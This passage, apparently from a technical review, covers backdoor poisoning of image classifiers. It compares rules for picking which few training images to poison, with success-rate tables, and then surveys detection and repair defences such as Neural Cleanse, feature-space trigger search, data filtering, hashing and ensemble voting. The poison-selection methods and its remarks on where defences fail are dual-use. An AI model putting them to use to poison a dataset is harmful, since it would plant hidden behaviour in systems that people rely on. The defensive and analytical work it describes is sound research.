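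Across four triggers and four defences, images near the boundary gave the highest success rate in 15 of 16 cases. In some of these cases even the highest rate was low, and a backdoor that works 20% of the time is of little use to an attacker.

### Mostly a difference of aims

The two groups disagree less than their advice suggests, because their goals differ. Wu, Han and colleagues want to poison as few images as possible, while He and colleagues fix the number and want the images to blend in. He and colleagues' theory predicts that, without a defence, a poisoned image works better the further it is from the target class, provided the trigger moves it clear of its own class. As predicted, images near the boundary did worst for all four triggers in their undefended experiments, 2 to 6 percentage points below random ones.

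The rules also measure different things. One is applied to the clean image in a clean network and the other to the triggered image in a backdoored network, so an image could be near the boundary by the first measure and far from the target by the second.

Fewer poisoned images are also harder to detect, so an attacker might avoid detection better with 40 images far from the target than with 100 near the boundary. He and colleagues tested every rule with the same number of images and didn't test the RD score, so their results can't show which choice is harder to detect.

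### When the attacker has only the target class

In a clean-label attack on the class "aeroplane", the network learns little about the trigger from a typical aeroplane image, so an odd-looking one is more useful.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, consider an attacker who supplies all the images of one class but can't locate the boundary, because they see neither the other classes nor the victim's network. Under one of the paper's selection rules, the attacker extracts features from the images with a public pretrained network, computes each image's average cosine distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the class, and poisons the images with the largest averages. Under another, the attacker trains a surrogate model to distinguish the target class from unrelated TinyImageNet images, then poisons the target-class images with the highest loss.

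They poisoned 250 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, or 5% of the class, and attacked a ResNet-18:

| Trigger | Random | Most isolated | Highest loss against unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 30.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Blended | 28.9% | 47.7% | 43.0% |
| SIG (a wave pattern) | 50.3% | 81.7% | 72.9% |

The gains were much smaller on a set of German traffic signs, which look quite different from the pictures used to pretrain the network. Choosing isolated images raised the success rate of BadNets from 5.7% to at most 10.4% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the target class.

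An attacker who can see every class can choose images more effectively by considering which classes the network confuses them with, as well as how often. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* compares rules for choosing which 500 CIFAR-10 images to poison. Choosing by loss raised the success rate of a BadNets patch from 37% to 53%. Choosing by forgetting events, in which the network misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly, raised it to 72%. A refined rule reached 82% by giving more weight to forgetting events in which the network mistook the image for a class rarely confused with the target class.

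In both kinds of attack, the useful images seem to be those whose content least supports the target label. For an aeroplane that keeps its true label, this probably means an image close to another class, while for a cat relabelled "dog" it means one far from the dogs. Distance to the boundary alone therefore can't be a good measure of an image's value, because the attacker wants it small in the first case and large in the second.

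### Spreading the images out

All these rules score images one at a time, so they can pick many that are nearly alike. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* when they scored CIFAR-10 images by how little the trigger changed their features, on the theory that such images are hard to relabel. The 500 highest-scoring images worked better than the 500 lowest-scoring ones but worse than 500 random ones. Drawing 500 at random from the top 5,000 worked better than random selection. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) similarly reports that, for language models, pushing a single per-example score too far can lower the attack's success.

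DFCS, the rule that Yang, Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, selects images by clustering them rather than scoring them individually. It computes features for every image outside the target class with a public pretrained network, groups the images by those features into as many clusters as there are images to poison, and takes the image nearest the centre of each cluster. The attacker then adds the trigger and the false label to the selected images. The selection uses neither the trigger nor any class boundary.

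| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images | Random | RD score | Best rival | DFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 20 | 87.3% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets | 150 | 83.8% | 89.5% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| TinyImageNet, Blended | 100 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Imagenette, BadNets | 23 | 68.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 96.1% |
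| Imagenette, Blended | 94 | 86.3% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 95.0% |

DFCS averaged 96.30%, which was on average 4.60 percentage points higher than the best of six other methods in each setting. Those six did not include the boundary rule from He et al., so there is still no direct comparison between it and DFCS.

The first row is also a useful reference point for the gathering attacks. A plain patch on 20 well-chosen images came within a percentage point of Eminence's 99.0% in its own comparison on CIFAR-10. Eminence needed only five images, but it also needed a trigger optimised on a surrogate. DFCS is demanding in a different way, because the attacker must be able to see the whole training set and alter any image outside the target class. By contrast, an attacker who has bought an expired web domain can choose only among the images listed there.

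Further tests on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch help explain DFCS's advantage. Random images with the same mix of classes did 11 points worse than DFCS, so the class mix isn't the reason. Random images from the same clusters did 7 points worse, so it matters that each image is typical of its cluster. The k-center method also spreads images out, but it tends to pick outliers because it tries to leave no image far from a chosen one. It scored only about 51%.

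Yang, Chen and colleagues offer a partial theory. They estimate, to first order, how much poisoning each image would raise the target's lead on a triggered test image. They then bound the gap between the average effect of the chosen images and the average over all the images they could have chosen:

$$\text{gap} \le \eta L \sqrt{\Delta_2} + \eta M \Gamma.$$

$\Delta_2$ is the mean squared distance from an image to the nearest chosen one. $\Gamma$ is large when some chosen images represent far more of the data than others, although each counts equally in training. $L$ limits how quickly the effect changes across feature space, $M$ limits its size, and $\eta$ sets the scale. The bound shows that a well-spread set resembles the whole pool, but not that it is the best set, since an attacker would presumably prefer images with a larger effect than average.

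These results weaken the idea that distance to the boundary determines an image's value, but they don't refute it. The RD score beat random selection in all six settings, by about 8 points on average, compared with 13 for DFCS. Images near the centre of a cluster may also tend to be far from class boundaries, and Yang, Chen and colleagues don't report those distances. Poisoning the image nearest the boundary in each cluster, and then the one furthest from it, would separate the two effects.

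Li, Xia and colleagues found that an image's usefulness came from its interaction with the trigger, not from the image alone, and *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) also makes the choice of images depend on the trigger. But DFCS, which ignores the trigger, still did better than selection by forgetting events in every setting, so an attacker doesn't seem to need to account for the interaction, even if it is real.

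### When the trigger makes every image look alike

Which images the attacker poisons should matter much less for an attack like Eminence, whose trigger is meant to give all images nearly the same features. If the triggered images form a tight enough cluster, a network that learns to put any one of them in the target class will put the rest there too. Forgetting events and the RD score would barely differ between images, because the network would respond to every triggered image in nearly the same way. The other selection rules would still find differences between the clean images, but the trigger would remove most of those differences. Choosing images that are spread out would also help little, because the triggered images would all lie in one small region.

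If the features gather only partly in the victim's network, though, the choice could still matter a lot.

Nobody appears to have tested whether selecting which images to poison helps when the trigger is also optimised. Feng and colleagues' published ablations of Eminence and ShadowPrint don't vary which images carry the trigger. Wu, Han and colleagues left the combination to future work, and the main DFCS experiments use only the BadNets and Blended triggers.

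The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested Narcissus with 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with the least isolated images, 56% with random ones and 90% with the most isolated. The choice of images therefore still matters when the trigger is optimised. However, Narcissus is a clean-label attack and isn't designed to gather images in one place.

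A direct test would be to repeat Eminence's attack separately with five random images, five near the boundary, and five chosen by DFCS. If the trigger gathers features in the victim's network as intended, the three success rates should be nearly equal.

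## Detecting and removing these backdoors

In a network with a working backdoor, a small change, the trigger, moves images from every class into the target class. The smallest change that does this for all images therefore can't be larger than the trigger. A defender who has the trained network can search for such a small change without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data.

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and each class's score is the value of one feature. A typical image has a value of 2 in its own class's feature and 0 in the other two. A fourth feature is 0 in every clean image and affects no score. The shortest single vector that takes typical images of all three classes to the edge of the dog class has a length of 1.63, and the other two classes give the same figure. Poisoning then gives the fourth feature a weight of 2 in the dog score. A trigger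 that raises this feature by slightly more than 1 now turns any typical image into a dog, and the shortest shared change is smaller still:

| Class that all images move into | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| Dog | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| Truck | 1.63 | 1.48 |

The dog class stands out. This calculation doesn't use the number of poisoned images, so in principle it could expose a backdoor that came from five images as well as one that came from 5,000. Detection depends on how strongly the network has learned the trigger.

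### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, applied this idea to pixels. Their defender has the network and a set of correctly labelled images, and treats each class in turn as a possible target. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

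For class $t$, the defender looks for the pattern and mask that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x'), t\big) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|.$$

The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that each candidate trigger worked on more than 99% of clean images. The search produces one mask size per class.

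The last step is to check whether any mask is unusually small. Suppose a network has seven classes, with mask sizes of 16, 50, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 90 pixels. The median is 65. The distances from it are 49, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 25, and their median is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest mask therefore has an anomaly index of $49/14.8 = 3.3$. Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2, so it flags only this class. Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely changes them.

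Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four with BadNets patches and two from an attack whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In the BadNets networks, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and somewhat smaller. In one of the other two, the recovered trigger was elsewhere in the image and covered about 311 pixels, compared with 3,481 for the original. Every recovered trigger worked at least 97.5% of the time.

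The search can be slow because it runs once per class. Searching a face-recognition network that covered 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, but stopping early for unlikely classes cut this to 1.3 hours. Wang and colleagues also proposed using the recovered trigger to repair the network, either by removing the neurons that respond to it or by training the network to ignore it. They found that 1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer were enough to make the backdoor work.

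In the BadNets networks, 10% to 20% of the training data was poisoned, and the triggers were small patches. Mask size is a natural measure for a patch, but less so for a faint pattern or a slight warping, because these change the whole image.

### Finding the change in feature space

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, avoid this problem by measuring the shared change in feature space, as in the three-class example. For each class $k$, they find the shortest vector $s_k$ that satisfies

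$$\langle w_k - w_j,\; z_i + s_k \rangle \ge 0$$

for every clean image $i$ and every rival class $j$. This puts class $k$ level with or ahead of every rival on every image. (The formula leaves out the constant terms in the class scores, which a defender should put back if the network has them.) For each rival, only the image that needs the largest push matters, so CIFAR-10 requires just nine conditions per class. The problem is convex, which means that a standard solver can find the best answer without getting stuck in a worse one.

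The defender then subtracts the average length from each class's length and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative score suggests a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tested six attacks on ResNet-18 networks, using German traffic signs as a third dataset:

| Dataset | Lowest score, clean network | Lowest scores, backdoored networks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
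| Traffic signs | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

The true target class had the lowest score in all 18 backdoored networks. The CIFAR-10 scores look less extreme partly because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. With ten classes, no score can fall below −3, so −2.92 is close to the minimum.

To remove the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the network on clean images with the loss

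$$\ell\big(g(z_i), y_i\big) + \beta\, \ell\big(g(z_i + s_t), y_i\big),$$

where $g$ is the final layer, $t$ is the suspected target class and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The network has to recognise a cat both normally and after the shift towards "dog". In the three-class example, this would push down the weight on the fourth feature. Iwahana and colleagues gave the defender clean images equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

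| Dataset | Average attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 2.4% | 93.7%, 92.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.0%, 2.4% | 94.2%, 93.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.8%, 0.4% | 62.2%, 58.9% |

The weakest result was for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the attack still succeeded 10.9% of the time after the repair.

These results are strong, but the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, a thousand times the rate in the five-image attacks. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test ShadowPrint or Eminence. Since the code for Eminence is public, a researcher could train a network with five poisoned images, compute the ten lengths and see whether the target class stands out.

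### When a clean class looks suspicious

Clean networks also have short routes between classes, such as universal perturbations, and some classes are much easier to enter this way than others. A detector that looks for an unusually short route can therefore flag a class that nobody attacked.

For example, the clean TinyImageNet network's lowest score was −2.45, so the threshold of −2 that worked on the other datasets would have raised a false alarm. The class with that score also had the second-lowest score in four of the six backdoored TinyImageNet networks, behind only the real target, which suggests that it is naturally easy to enter. The number of classes also matters. If 200 scores followed a normal distribution, four or five would fall below −2 by chance.

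Neural Cleanse had a similar problem with the 1,283-person face network, where it flagged the real target and 23 other people. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 2 would flag about 29 people by chance, although Neural Cleanse flagged nobody in the clean version of that network. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms useful because the flagged classes are more vulnerable than the rest.

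Iwahana and colleagues use a stricter threshold for TinyImageNet than for the other two datasets but give no rule for choosing one. Their value of −3.5 falls between the values for the clean network and the weakest attack, but a defender wouldn't normally have both to compare. Training a few networks on trusted data would at least show which classes are naturally easy to enter.

A defender can also repair every class without first identifying the target. Iwahana and colleagues tried this by using the vector for a randomly chosen class at each step of fine-tuning. Average attack success fell to 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 3.9% on TinyImageNet, only slightly higher than when they identified the target first. The main drawback was on TinyImageNet, where clean accuracy fell to 53.8% instead of 58.9%.

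### Anyone with the network can find a trigger

Others besides the attacker can use the short route across the decision boundary. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, found working triggers for backdoored networks without access to the original trigger or any training data.

One study first made each network less sensitive to noise by using a second network to clean up noisy copies of an image, then averaging the first network's predictions on them. It then computed large adversarial changes to test images. In backdoored networks, these changes often contained dense patches of colour, and a person could crop a patch or copy its colour to make a new trigger. In a five-class ImageNet network with a BadNets backdoor, the best new trigger worked on 89.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for the original. The new triggers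 beat the originals in all six ImageNet networks in the main comparison.

This weakness seems specific to backdoored classifiers. In a small user study, patches that participants made worked on 97% of images in backdoored networks and only 6% in clean ones. The same adversarial images helped people spot backdoors. Five participants who used them identified 89% of networks correctly as clean or backdoored, while five others who saw maps of the most influential pixels identified 52% correctly, about the same as guessing.

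The method applies only to patch triggers, and someone has to notice the suspicious patch. The ImageNet attacks also used 400 to 1,000 poisoned images, with just 800 clean training images per class. A backdoor created with five poisoned images might leave fainter traces. Still, a company that finds a backdoor in its classifier can't assume that only the original attacker can use it.

### Six defences against the gathering attacks

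Feng and colleagues tested ShadowPrint and Eminence against three detectors that examine images while the network is in use. They also tested Eminence against three methods that protect or repair the network.

| Defence | What it measures or changes | ShadowPrint | Eminence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | Flags images that produce unusual correlations between the network's internal features | 5–6% detected | Recall mostly under 10% |
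| SCALE-UP | Multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same | 0% detected | Higher recall |
| IBD-PSC | Scales some of the network's parameters and checks whether its confidence in the label survives | 0.4–12% detected | Recall mostly under 10% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Isolates training images whose loss falls unusually early, then makes the network unlearn them | Not tested | Attack success above 85% |
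| Attention distillation | Fine-tunes a copy on clean images and trains the suspect network to focus on the same parts of each image | Not tested | Attack success above 85% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Retrains on clean images, favouring parameters at which small changes hardly affect the loss | Not tested | Attack success above 85% |

ShadowPrint describes detectors' recall, the share of triggered images they catch, as below 0.12%. But the highest recall in its table is 0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 12%.

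The SCALE-UP results are hard to reconcile. The detector found nothing in any of the six ShadowPrint settings, but against Eminence it beat the other two detectors on recall and on a score that penalises false alarms. Feng and colleagues attribute its success against Eminence to its aggressive design and expect it to do worse at realistic, lower poison rates, but their default rate was already 0.01%. Because the two attacks are so alike, a difference in how the detector was set up is at least as likely to explain the conflicting results.

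The attackers also ran these tests themselves, and they have little reason to work to get the best out of a defence. Iwahana and colleagues, who had no stake in the attacks, found that sharpness-aware fine-tuning cut the average success of the six attacks they tested to 2.0% on CIFAR-10 but only to 34% on traffic signs. Testing a repair method in a single setting may therefore reveal little about how well it works.

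The 85% figure is also hard to interpret without the trigger's success rate on a clean network, which Feng and colleagues don't report.

### Five images among 50,000

Removing the poisoned images before training would prevent the backdoor from forming. Some false alarms are acceptable, since a filter that wrongly discards 1% of CIFAR-10 still leaves 49,500 images to train on. But the filter has to catch nearly every poisoned image. If it has a 90% chance of catching each of five poisoned images, independently, at least one gets through 41% of the time. One can be enough, since a single checkerboard image gave an average success rate of 74%.

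A similar problem appears in speech recognition. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that removes over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most cases, and never more than 8% of the clean ones. But the number of poisoned recordings left matters more than the percentage removed. Removing 99% still left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate jump.

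Many filters also need the poisoned images to form a sizeable group. One common clue, described in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), is that networks often learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses this clue to keep the half of the training set with the lowest loss, where the poison is more concentrated, and then repeats the process. Each halving can at most double the poison rate. Starting from five poisoned images in 50,000, it would take 12 halvings, each keeping all five, to get down to about 12 images. This is unlikely, because the method's own results show that some clean images have losses as low as the poisoned ones.

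Recent defenses have mostly been tested at poison rates well above the 0.01% used in the five-image attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch to the network that is meant to absorb the backdoor during training, leaving the main network clean. The paper tests poison rates from 1% to 50% and calls 1% "extremely low", though it is 100 times the rate of the five-image attacks. The branch also absorbs the backdoor faster when there is more poison. Defenders don't appear to have published results at 0.01% on the benchmarks that Feng and colleagues use.

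Some newer detectors examine individual images more closely, which may work better when few images are poisoned. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that statistics for a whole class can miss poisoned images that blend in with it. Its detector reconstructs each image's features from a few clean reference images and looks for consistent patterns in the reconstruction errors. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but a consistent pattern may be hard to establish from five poisoned images.

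*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) treats poisoned image-caption pairs as local outliers, points that are isolated compared with their neighbours. The defender ranks the training data by how isolated each pair is, and doesn't need to know the poison rate. If five poisoned images have almost the same features, each has four very close neighbours and then possibly a large gap before the nearest clean image. A detector that uses the ten nearest neighbours would pick up this gap. The tight cluster that is supposed to make the gathering attacks efficient could therefore make their poisoned images easier to detect, provided that clean images of the target class don't fill the space around it, and this would be worth testing.

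### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training tries to make the boundaries harder to cross. At each step, the defender makes the small changes to the training images that most increase the loss, then trains the network on the altered images with their original labels. This moves the boundaries away from the images, especially along the directions that adversarial changes exploit. Since many images share those directions, universal perturbations become weaker. The 2018 work on shared adversarial training found that these perturbations also become much less prone to push images towards one dominant class.

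Adversarial training should reduce the initial advantage of any trigger that relies on a shared direction. However, a poisoned image keeps its false label during this training, so learning the trigger still lowers the network's training loss. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training usually changes pixel values by at most 8 out of 255, so it can be expected to protect only against changes of about that size. It could even make a backdoor easier to learn, because it reduces the network's reliance on many faint natural features, which makes a strong, consistent trigger relatively more useful for classification.

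The effect of adversarial training should depend on which of the two explanations for the low poison rates is right. If these attacks work because triggered images lie close to a boundary, backdooring an adversarially trained network should take more poisoned samples. If they work because the trigger points in a direction where clean images hardly vary, adversarial training may make little difference, since it concentrates on directions that already affect the network's prediction. Feng and colleagues list adversarial training among the precautions a victim might take, but they don't test it.

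The nearest evidence comes from shared adversarial unlearning, which repairs a trained network by using adversarial changes to find and unlearn features that the backdoor relies on. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, it reduced average attack success to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on traffic signs. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.7% to 90.0%, a larger loss than with their own method. The tests again used a 10% poison rate, and the repair used clean images, which makes this an easier test than adversarial training on data that still contains the poison.

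### Provenance and second opinions

Checks on where images come from don't depend on how many of them are poisoned. The curator of a dataset can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file changes at all. Anyone who downloads the images can recompute the hashes and discard any image whose hash doesn't match. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain that hosted some of the images and replaces one of them, however faint the trigger is. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and can't help if an image was already poisoned when the curator computed its hash.

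A defender can check the labels with a separately trained model. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a model trained without the poisoned data will probably still classify it as a cat. If the model's predictions differ from 5% of the correct labels in CIFAR-10, the defender has about 2,500 images to discard or inspect, probably including most of the mislabelled poison. Clean-label poison would pass this check because its labels are correct.

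*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses the public model CLIP to separate suspicious training data from the rest. Existing repair methods can then use the remaining data as their source of clean images. When these methods could draw on the whole poisoned dataset, they produced 35 successful defences, 50% more than when they were given a clean set equal to 5% of the training data.

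Comparing the classifier's labels with those of a second, clean model can also reveal triggered images while the classifier is in use. The checkerboard trigger produced the target label 95.7% of the time in a backdoored network but only 5.2% of the time in a clean one, so the two would disagree on at least 90% of triggered images. The comparison is less useful against the positive triggers of Huang and colleagues, which worked 99.9% of the time after poisoning and 74.8% of the time on a clean network, so disagreement is guaranteed on only about 25% of triggered images. Ordinary mistakes also cause disagreements, but two networks that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of clean images.

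By training more models, the defender can get a guarantee that is strongest when few images are poisoned. Suppose they split CIFAR-10 into 50 fixed groups of 1,000 images, train a separate network on each and let the networks vote. Five poisoned images can affect at most five networks. If 35 vote "cat" and 10 vote "dog", changing five votes from "cat" to "dog" still leaves "cat" ahead by 30 to 15, so those five images can't have decided the result, whatever trigger they carry. If the defender also knows who contributed each image, they can put all of one contributor's images in the same group, which limits that contributor to one vote. The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each network learns from only 1,000 images.
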